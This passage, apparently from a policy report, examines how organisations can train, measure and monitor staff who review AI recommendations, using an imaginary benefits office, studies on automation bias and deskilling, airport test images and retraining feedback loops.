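The ICO's *Task 5* sets out a syllabus for staff who make decisions with an AI's help. They should learn the basics of machine learning, the system's strengths and limits, and how to use its results as evidence when making their own judgements. Trainers should explain signs of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, and avoid describing the system as if it were human.

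The syllabus covers automation bias and its opposite, which the ICO calls automation-distrust bias. Reviewers with the second bias tend to disregard a system's output because they are sceptical of the technology in general. A course can also describe the fear of blame that keeps some reviewers from overriding the system, but only managers can remove the reason for that fear.

Staff must also learn to weigh an output against the individual case. Trainers can teach this with simple counts. Suppose the AI at the imaginary benefits office gets 50 files wrong and 950 right each week. A payslip covering two months appears in 30 of the files it gets wrong and 19 of those it gets right. The AI is therefore wrong on 30 of the 49 files with such a payslip, or 61%, but on only about 2% of the files without one. A caseworker who spots such a payslip should set the recommendation aside and work out the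 monthly income.

The ICO's checklist has no item on how to override a recommendation. The office should add one, because a caseworker who has never overridden a recommendation may hesitate the first time. Each trainee could override the recommendation in a practice file, write the accompanying note and see what the next colleague receives.

### The literacy duty in EU law

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required organisations to deal with staff's "AI literacy" since February 2025. It originally required them to ensure a sufficient level, as far as they could. The Digital Omnibus softened this requirement, a change that Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026.

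*AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the current wording of the duty. Organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf. They must consider what these people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. According to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a stricter duty would not suit every kind of organisation and would burden smaller ones.

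According to the Bundesnetzagentur, organisations need no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It recommends that they record what each course covered, how long it lasted and who attended, and repeat training as systems change. It also warns that poor AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone suffers harm.

A benefits office could probably satisfy Article 4 with a sensible short course and good records. Article 26 will require more, because overseers must be competent and an attendance list doesn't show competence.

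### Trained doctors and wrong advice

Before they tested warning lights, Qazi and colleagues studied whether trained doctors could resist wrong advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports their randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

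Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against them, and their proposed next steps.

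| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was probably larger on the three cases with faulty advice, since the average also includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the second group scored about 62% on the cases with faulty advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some may not have seen the errors.

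Twenty hours of training therefore did not make wrong advice harmless. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because, as Sánchez points out, it included no untrained doctors. Without the course, the doctors might have lost 25 points to the errors, or the same 14. To find out, researchers would need four groups, with both trained and untrained doctors split between sound and faulty advice. The benefit of training would be the difference between the points lost to faulty advice by untrained and trained doctors.

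The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it does not show that partly wrong advice is worse than none. In an earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), trained doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. As in the later trial, all the doctors had taken the training, so the 29-point difference measures the value of access to the model, not of the training.

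*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, comparing French pupils aged 13 to 15 who attended with others who did not. In the workshop, pupils practised judging prompts and answers on tasks unlike those in the test. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

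Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who did not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging the chatbot's answers, and their final scores were modestly higher. Timetables decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start, and nobody tested whether the habits lasted beyond two days. The pupils' ratings of their own skills and attitudes did not reliably predict what they did, so an office that judges its course by feedback forms may learn little about how caseworkers will behave.

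### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Experiments suggest that instructions can reduce automation bias. However, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that the bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had students classify images of invented tissue samples with help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. Students who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer wrong suggestions than students who were told it was right 80% of the time. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistake later, when they worked alone. In a further experiment, however, people who were warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who had no AI.

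The office could therefore tell caseworkers that the system gets 50 files in 1,000 wrong, instead of calling it 95% accurate. This is easy to do but may make little difference. Vicente and Matute cite research by Kim and Song in which both ways of stating the figure reduced reliance on the AI equally.

Practice with an aid that sometimes fails is more effective than a warning alone. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The 24 engineering students first learned to find faults by hand. The researchers then told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students but missed two of ten faults for the other half,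 and the experimenter made sure the second group noticed.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups did about equally well, because by then everyone had seen it fail.

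The benefit did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information needed to prove it wrong. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

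Each group had about a dozen students, and they were tested straight after training, so these results are little evidence of how experienced staff would perform months later. They do suggest that caseworkers should practise separately on each kind of failure, such as a misread payslip, which resembles the wrong diagnosis, and an overlooked exemption, which is more like the missed fault.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends training with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. In a pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limits and then worked with a chatbot. A stronger test would randomly assign working staff to either a lecture or practice on real AI failures, then compare the two groups several months later.

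Such a test should also measure the harm from too much suspicion. At the benefits office, raising the false override rate by one percentage point would cancel almost all the gain from raising the detection rate from 40% to 60%. Practice files should therefore include many sound recommendations, and trainers should discuss needless overrides as well as missed errors.

Training is cheap enough to be worth trying even on weak evidence. A seven-hour course for ten caseworkers would cost the benefits office €1,260 in staff time. If each error costs €400, the course would pay for itself by preventing four more errors than it caused.

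### Do unaided skills fade?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without such software before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software came into routine use, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

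Doctors and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Sánchez notes that a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain the drop, and that the study does not show a lasting loss. The doctors might also have searched less carefully without losing any ability. That would still harm patients, but closer attention might correct it without retraining.

A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

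| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, there was no sign that they had learned anything lasting from it.

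The doctors in the Polish study were using AI for some patients and working without it for others, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. This is little reassurance to an office that plans to keep its system, because during an outage its caseworkers would be in the position of the Polish doctors.

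The Norwegian result also does not rule out some loss of skill, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easier to miss. Because the AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

Other studies are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite research by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady for three years after AI was introduced, although improvement with experience may have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations. But they studied only six doctors, so individual differences could explain much of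 that result.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Bainbridge's 1983 paper explains why skills might fade and why this matters most when the automation works well. An operator takes over from an automatic system when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running. But skills deteriorate without use, and the automation has taken away the daily work that maintained them, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced.

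Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so an operator who has only watched may know the rules but struggle to work out what is going wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

She also warned that the first generation to supervise an automatic system has an advantage over later ones because it learned to do the job by hand. At the benefits office, today's caseworkers decided files for years before the AI arrived, but someone who joins next year may never have decided one alone. Good results in the early years therefore do not prove that the arrangement will last.

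Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators take manual control for a short time in each shift or, where that was impractical, to give them a simulator. She noted that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, though they can still teach general ways of investigating a problem.

### How pilots keep in practice

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert after an analysis of flight data showed an increase in manual flying errors. The FAA warned that continuous use of automatic systems does not reinforce manual skills, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. Airlines were to cover this in their operating policies as well as in training.

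Since 2019, FAA rules have required airline pilots to train in simulators for situations that are too dangerous to practise with passengers on board. The exercises include flying by hand with unreliable speed readings and recovering from a full stall, in which the wings lose lift.

To test which skills fade, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

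The equivalent at the benefits office would be a caseworker who can still read a payslip but no longer thinks to ask whether an exemption applies. Practice should therefore cover whole decisions, including working out what to look for, and not just checking figures.

### AI-free files, outage drills and refresher tests

An AI-free day is the simplest practice for an office to copy. The benefits office handles about 200 files a day. Without the system, each file would take 40 minutes instead of 20, so an AI-free day would take 67 extra hours and cost €1,200. Holding one every four weeks would cost the same and cover as many files as having caseworkers decide 50 random files a week before they see the AI's answer. The weekly files are better for keeping in practice because they give each caseworker more than three hours of unaided work every week, without a monthly backlog.

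Randomly chosen files offer little practice on rare problems, though. If an exemption applies to one file in 500, a caseworker who decides five files a week unaided will see it in those files about once every two years. A refresher test can include it on purpose. The caseworker knows the test is an exercise, has no AI and discusses the answers afterwards, unlike a reviewer who is given a hidden test case.

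An outage drill tests the office's preparations as well as its staff's skills. With ten caseworkers, half a day without the system would leave about 52 files undecided, and clearing them would take about 17 hours once the system was back. The drill might show that nobody can find the paper forms, or that no one has decided which applicants come first when the office can handle only half its usual files.

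The office's clauses might read:

1. New staff. Caseworkers decide their first 100 files without the AI, and an experienced colleague checks each one. They then practise on past AI errors of every known kind, mixed with sound recommendations.
2. Regular practice. Each caseworker decides at least five files a week before seeing the AI's answer.
3. Refresher tests. Twice a year, caseworkers decide 20 old files without the AI, half of them involving rare rules. Managers use the results to plan training, not to set pay.
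4. Outage drills. Twice a year, the team leader switches the system off for half a day without notice. Urgent applications come first.
5. Skill check. Every three months, the team leader compares the error rate on unaided decisions with that of earlier periods.

The figures in clauses 1 to 3 are guesses, because none of these studies establishes how much practice is enough. Clause 5 would help the office adjust them. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the caseworkers' error rate from 4% to 8%, the office needs about 550 unaided decisions in each period. At 50 files a week, that would take 11 weeks. The office can't judge individual caseworkers this way, because each would contribute only about 55 decisions and two or three errors in that time.

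An office that uses a routing rule has a further reason to protect practice time. If the caseworkers' error rate rose from 4% to 8%, the threshold would rise from 7% to 11%, and the AI would decide more of the files. Caseworkers would then get less practice and perhaps make more errors, which would raise the threshold again. The routing formula includes the cost of a caseworker's time on each file but not the skill that the work maintains, so the office should set a minimum number of files for caseworkers to decide unaided, and keep to it whenever the threshold is recalculated.

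## Can an organisation tell real review from routine approval?

A caseworker whose skills are intact can still approve files without reading them, and the signature doesn't show whether they read the file. To tell the difference, an office has to measure the review itself. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy AI agents, treats the success rate of human review as something to either measure or state openly as an assumption. The EDPS checklist suggests two indicators, the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and recommends regular reports on them to management.

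### The reviewer as part of the process

*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) compares oversight of AI to quality control in a factory. A person who takes part in every decision is part of the process that produces it. Oversight is the job of somebody outside that process who watches its results and can change it, as a quality assurance committee does in a factory. Reviewers get tired and work under pressure, so their work needs checking too. The argument is based on control theory and interviews with ten managers in Spain, most of whom used AI for commercial tasks such as pricing. It does not show that offices organised this way catch more errors.

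Annex 22 is the EU's draft set of rules on AI in medicine manufacturing. Under the text published by PIC/S, a manufacturer that tests a model less because a human operator makes the decision must describe the operator's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and ensure that the operator's training and consistency are "monitored like any other manual process".

Annex 22 is not yet in force. The consultation closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026 the EMA expected to finish by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The text was still a draft in November, and its wording may change.

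A case from the same industry shows why somebody has to look at many reviews together. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing deviations. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari's review compared several months of ratings by site, one site had only medium and low ones. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing plant, but this site did packaging. When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, the model rated the event low or medium, even though some of those events should have been rated high.

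### Override rate

The easiest figure to collect is the share of files on which reviewers override the AI. ICO's *Human review*, a set of audit controls, expects organisations to keep a log of overrides with the reasons for them. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, the override rate is

*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different reviewers can produce the same figure. At the imaginary benefits office, where 5% of recommendations are wrong, each of the ten caseworkers reviews about 100 files a week.

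| Caseworker | Overrides per 100 files | Chance of approving 100 files in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% |
| Catches 40% of errors, no false overrides | 2 | 13% |
| Catches 40% of errors, 2% false overrides | 3.9 | 2% |
| Catches every error, no false overrides | 5 | 0.6% |
| Overrides 5% of files at random | 5 | 0.6% |

The last two rows have the same override rate, although one caseworker is always right and the other does no better than chance. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

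A low override rate is also ambiguous. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That holds only over enough files. If all ten caseworkers caught 40% of errors and made no false overrides, one or two of them would still have no overrides in an average week. Four such weeks in a row for the same caseworker would be much stronger evidence, because someone who catches 40% of errors has about a 0.03% chance of approving 400 files in a row, compared with 13% for someone who catches only 10%.

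How often a careful reviewer overrides the AI also depends on the AI's accuracy. If it were wrong on only 1% of files, a caseworker who caught every error would have a 37% chance of a week without overrides. When the override rate falls, the AI may have improved, reviewers may have stopped looking, or managers may have discouraged overrides, as in Poland's job centres. The office can check whether the AI has improved by measuring its error rate on a random sample of files. If the error rate is still 5% but overrides have dropped from 3.9% to 1%, the reviewing has changed.

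### Time and reasons

Review time is most useful for identifying reviews that cannot have happened. A caseworker who approves a file with 12 pages of evidence after 15 seconds has not read it. Review time is less informative in other cases, because a caseworker can leave a file open over lunch, and an experienced one may rightly refuse an application within a minute because a required document is missing.

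An average review time can hide routine approval. A caseworker who spends one minute on half the files and 39 minutes on the other half averages 20 minutes, which is what the office planned. The team leader should look at the spread of times for files of similar length. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds two useful comparisons: the median review time against the time available, and against the number of files waiting. If reviews get shorter whenever the queue gets longer, the cause is probably the workload, not the caseworker.

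If caseworkers give written reasons for approvals as well as overrides, those reasons can show whether anyone opened the papers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, to look for rubber-stamping. "Income within limit" could go on any file, but "The March payslip covers two months, so monthly income is €1,100" could only come from someone who had read the payslip, unless the AI's explanation included it. An auditor could take 20 approvals and check whether each reason names a fact from the papers that is relevant to the benefit rules.

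Reasons are easy to fake, though. Caseworkers can paste a sentence that passed last month's audit or have a chatbot write one. Identical wording across many files is a good reason to look more closely, but varied wording is only weak evidence of real review.

### A second reader and the appeals record

A second caseworker who decides a sample of files without seeing the AI's answer gives the office an independent comparison. This office would learn almost nothing about the quality of review from how often the two caseworkers agree, though the EDPS wants organisations to document that rate.

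If the first caseworker catches 40% of the wrong decisions and overrides 2% of the correct ones, 49 of the week's 1,000 decisions are wrong after review. If the second reader is wrong on 4% of files, independently of the first caseworker, the two would disagree on 8.5% of files. They would disagree on 8.6% if the first caseworker approved everything.

A more useful measure is how often the reviewer also overrode the AI on the files where the second reader disagrees with it. The second reader would disagree with the AI on about 86 of 1,000 files. The AI is wrong in 48 of these, and the second reader is wrong in the other 38.

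| Reviewer | Also overrode the AI, of these 86 files |
|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 (0%) |
| Catches 40% of errors, 2% false overrides | 20 (23%) |
| Catches every error, no false overrides | 48 (56%) |

This measure takes time to give a useful result, because a sample of 50 files a week would contain only about four such disagreements. It also misses errors that the second reader shares with the AI. If both overlook the same exemption, for example, they agree and the file looks sound.

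Appeals bring in evidence from outside the office, but from an unrepresentative group, because nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received. Suppose about 25 of the 49 wrong decisions are refusals and one in ten of those applicants appeals. The office would see two or three justified appeals a week. If clearer letters raised the rate to one in five, that number would double without any change in the decisions, so an office with confusing letters would appear to make fewer mistakes.

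*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* says that people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. It also recommends testing whether people can use the appeal process, and tracking how long appeals take, how many succeed and whether the same fault returns. A different person has to re-examine the case. An appeal may succeed because the applicant sent a new document rather than because the reviewer missed something, so the office should record the cause each time.

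### Test cases

Test cases measure the detection rate most directly. The precision depends on the number of test cases, *n*. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) / *n*)

With a detection rate of 40%, 100 test cases give a margin of error of just under 10 percentage points, and 25 give a margin of 19 points. The benefits office runs 25 test cases a week, so it would have 100 after four weeks. A single caseworker, who sees two or three a week, would need 40 weeks, by which time the AI or the benefit rules may have changed. The office therefore has to pool its caseworkers' results, and an office with only two or three caseworkers should pool its results with those of other offices that use the same system.

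Test cases should include correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected everything would score 100%. If caseworkers wrongly override 2% of correct recommendations, it would take about 750 such cases to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. The office already decides real overrides a second time to work out the net gain from review, and using those results to find the rate would take less work.

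A single detection rate can also hide a serious weakness. Caseworkers who catch 90% of misread payslips and 10% of overlooked exemptions would score 50% on an even mix of the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar point about software, where a checker may work independently of the machine on one class of flaw but make the same mistakes as the machine on another. The office should report each type of error separately, which requires 100 test cases for each type.

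Reviewing 25 test cases with planted errors each week takes a little over eight hours and costs €150. The system has to stop decisions on these cases from taking effect. The EDPS would allow planted errors only if they harm neither the operators' performance nor the people affected by the decisions. The ICO lists a related idea, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option rather than a basic expectation.

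US regulators already require this kind of test of clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients or face sanctions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for transparency about how much AI developers delegate to AI agents, cites this rule and suggests a stricter measure for AI companies: the share of planted flaws that get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Developers have let outsiders test the monitors in this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the reviewers.

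### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport security has used test cases in daily work the longest. In threat image projection, software adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of the passenger bags a screener inspects. A screener who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener inspects the X-ray again without the item; otherwise, staff search the bag.

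Besides measurement, the fictional items serve to make threats less rare and to give screeners feedback they would otherwise seldom get. People are more likely to miss a target that rarely appears, and most screeners never see a real bomb.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than from which images each happened to see. A reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups, required 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because screeners were detecting more of the images and their scores became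 harder to tell apart. Where a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the recommended minimum is 0.8, which required 214 images on average.

Few offices could reach these numbers. A caseworker at the benefits office reviews about 2,600 files in half a year, which would mean about 75 test cases at this airport's rate of 2.9%. The comparison is rough, because reliability also depends on how much the caseworkers differ.

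Buser and colleagues then checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the fictional images were also more likely to find the real items. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items, 79%, than of the fictional ones. An office should therefore use test cases to compare periods or groups, and treat the detection rate as probably too high. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* adds another reason for caution, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

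Some fictional items also look unnatural. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners inspect bags with and without the projected items. In about one image in six, the item lay at an unnatural angle to its surroundings, which made it easier to find. Excluding these images would have raised the airport's measured miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%. A benefits office's test cases could have similar flaws, such as an application on last year's form or a fictional applicant whose name keeps reappearing. Using real past errors and changing only the identifying details would avoid most of these flaws.

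It is less clear how much the method improves the detection of real threats. Screeners found more fictional items as the four years went on, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether they had become better at the job or learned to recognise the images. The data also lacked usable figures on false alarms, so a screener who became suspicious of everything would have appeared to improve. Screeners who see threats only as projections may also assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it has added nothing. This is one reason airports still run covert tests.

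### Gaming, surveillance and quotas

Caseworkers who know what the office measures can improve their figures without reviewing more carefully. They can leave files open to lengthen the recorded review time, reuse a good reason, or warn each other about a test case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test sets confidential and rotating them. At 25 a week the office would use 1,300 test cases a year, so it would need to build up a stock of past errors or exchange them with other offices. The compliance officer should choose the files, because a team leader whose appraisal depends on the results has a reason to pick easy ones.

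Several measures together are harder to game than one. A caseworker who leaves files open will show long review times but will still miss the test cases. Overriding at random to look busy will produce a normal override rate, but the random overrides will show up when a colleague decides those files again.

Override quotas do the most damage. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of files and caseworkers override 3.9%. Managers notice the error rate and require caseworkers to override at least 5%, which means 11 more overrides a week. If caseworkers pick these without new evidence from files they would otherwise have approved, the AI will have been right on about 97% of them. The extra overrides would add ten or eleven wrong decisions a week and correct one every three weeks, at a net cost of about €4,100 a week. A maximum override rate does similar harm by leaving errors in place. The procedure should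 treat an unusual override rate as a reason to read files, and should never set a target rate.

The surveillance objection is more serious. A log of every click, pause and reason is also a record of the caseworker, and managers could use it to push people to work faster or to find grounds for dismissal. Caseworkers who feared this would be less willing to override the AI, and the monitoring is meant to protect that willingness. The office's ban on penalties for overrides should therefore also cover penalties based on these records.

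The small number of test cases is also a reason for restraint in judging individuals. Each caseworker would see about ten in four weeks. If all ten caseworkers had a true detection rate of 40%, each would have a 17% chance of catching two or fewer, so one or two people would look incompetent in a typical month through bad luck. Salgado-Criado adds that comparing people in such roles is feasible only when their positions and contexts are identical, which isn't the case when one caseworker takes the hardest files.

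The office can get most of the benefit from team figures. Caseworkers should know that test cases exist, as airport screeners do, and should learn the correct answer immediately after deciding one. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but EU rules require only extra training for those who fall below a threshold. The benefits office could likewise limit the consequences of a low score to extra training. When managers and caseworkers design the procedure together, they could agree which records managers may see with caseworkers' names attached.

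### When a measure crosses its limit

Salgado-Criado distinguishes a monitoring mode, in which warning thresholds prompt a closer look, from a response mode, in which the overseer isolates cases, overrides decisions, moves the process to a safe state or shuts it down. The ICO similarly expects organisations to document their target accuracy and tolerance in advance. Without a written limit, a manager can keep delaying action to wait for more data.

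Earlier figures for the benefits office imply that review covers the caseworkers' pay at a detection rate of 68% and adds more errors than it removes below 38%. To allow for chance, the office could set its warning limit below 68%, so that a warning is triggered when caseworkers catch the error in fewer than 60 of 100 test cases. If the true rate is 68%, the office would get a false warning in about 4% of four-week periods, or once every two years. If the true rate has fallen to 50%, it would get a warning 97% of the time.

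| Measure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases caught | Fewer than 60 of the last 100 | Team leader checks workload, screen design and the test cases, then arranges practice on the errors that caseworkers missed |
| Test cases caught | Fewer than 38 of the last 100 | Director moves the office to its fallback |
| Overrides by one caseworker | None in 400 files | A colleague decides that caseworker's most doubtful files again |
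| Overrides that prove right | Fewer than half over four weeks | Team leader discusses needless overrides with the team |
| Approvals too quick to have opened the papers | More than 2% in a week | Team leader lowers the daily maximum or finds out why |
| Successful appeals with one cause | Three in a month | Compliance officer looks for the same fault in other files |

The last two limits are guesses that the office would adjust with experience. An office with the 40% detection rate assumed so far would cross the first limit immediately, as it should, because review at that rate gains almost nothing.

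Each response starts with working conditions, since caseworkers may miss several test cases in a row because a new screen hides the payslips. The team leader would also tell caseworkers which errors they are missing, and the compliance officer would check whether those errors affect one group of applicants in particular.

The ICO expects a process for reviewing or overturning past decisions, for instance when one reviewer has made serious mistakes. If a caseworker approved 400 files without reading them, about 20 of the decisions are wrong. Roughly 17 of those should be among the 80 files the AI rated most likely to be wrong. A colleague could decide those 80 files again for €960.

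The ICO suggests a hybrid or manual process as the fallback, with an agreed period for developers to repair the system. The benefits office might have caseworkers decide the 200 most doubtful files each week without the AI and review the other 800 as usual. That would take 400 hours a week, and ten caseworkers have 350, so the procedure must specify who does the extra work or which applications wait. The director could end the fallback once caseworkers catch at least 60 of 100 new test cases. At 25 test cases a week, that takes four weeks, or two if the office doubles the number and pays another €150 a week.

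## Do staff corrections improve the AI or mislead it?

Organisations often promise in their procedures that staff corrections will feed back into the AI. Developers need examples of the system's errors to fix it, and the log of overrides may provide them. Whether the corrections help depends on how many are right and how many errors staff leave uncorrected.

At the imaginary benefits office, the loop starts when the AI recommends refusing an application. A caseworker reads the papers and grants it instead, and the log records "grant". Every few months the supplier trains a new version on the logged decisions, or an engineer writes a rule based on a pattern in them. The new version then makes recommendations on the next applications, and the log records the caseworkers' decisions on those too.

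At the rates assumed earlier, caseworkers make 39 overrides a week, of which 20 are right and 19 are wrong. If a supplier trained the AI only on overrides, almost half the corrections it used would be wrong. Training on all 1,000 decisions would also include the 30 wrong recommendations that caseworkers accepted.

If *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate, the share of wrong decisions after review is

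*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the next version copies these decisions perfectly, it will have this error rate. Repeated retraining in this way moves the error rate towards *f* / (*d* + *f*), whatever its starting value. The results below start from an error rate of 5%.

| Detection rate | False override rate | AI's error rate after one retraining | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
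| 40% | 1% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 2% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 2% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 9.1% |

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses this process in general terms. If people improve on the AI's answers however good the AI already is, each version is at least as good as the last until quality levels off. If people make the answers worse, quality falls until it levels off at a lower point. A firm that sees only its staff's decisions can't tell whether the AI is improving or getting worse.

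The paper also reports an experiment in which 1,408 people each solved ten puzzles with an AI's help. In each puzzle, they chose items for a bag with a weight limit, aiming for the highest total value. People improved on AI suggestions of many levels of quality, but they sometimes submitted a worse answer than the AI's, even though they could have compared the two totals. Paying them for good answers made no difference. Sühr and colleagues estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. Caseworkers have a harder job because a benefits file has no total to compare.

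The assumption of perfect copying is too simple for most real systems, which learn patterns and may average out scattered mistakes. The detection rate is also unlikely to stay fixed. In the earlier example, caseworkers catch 90% of misread payslips but only 10% of overlooked exemptions, and the AI makes 25 of each error a week. If retraining removed each kind of error at the rate caseworkers caught it, the total would halve from 50 to 25 a week, and nearly all the remaining errors would be overlooked exemptions. Caseworkers would then catch only 18% of errors, down from 50%.

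### Labels that confirm the AI

When reviewers are anchored by the AI's answer, their recorded decisions agree with it. Suppose the AI overlooks an exemption for carers in ten files a week and recommends refusal. Caseworkers see the recommendation before they decide, and accept it in nine of the ten files. The training data now contain nine wrong refusals and one correct grant, so the grant looks like a mistake and the next version becomes more likely to refuse carers.

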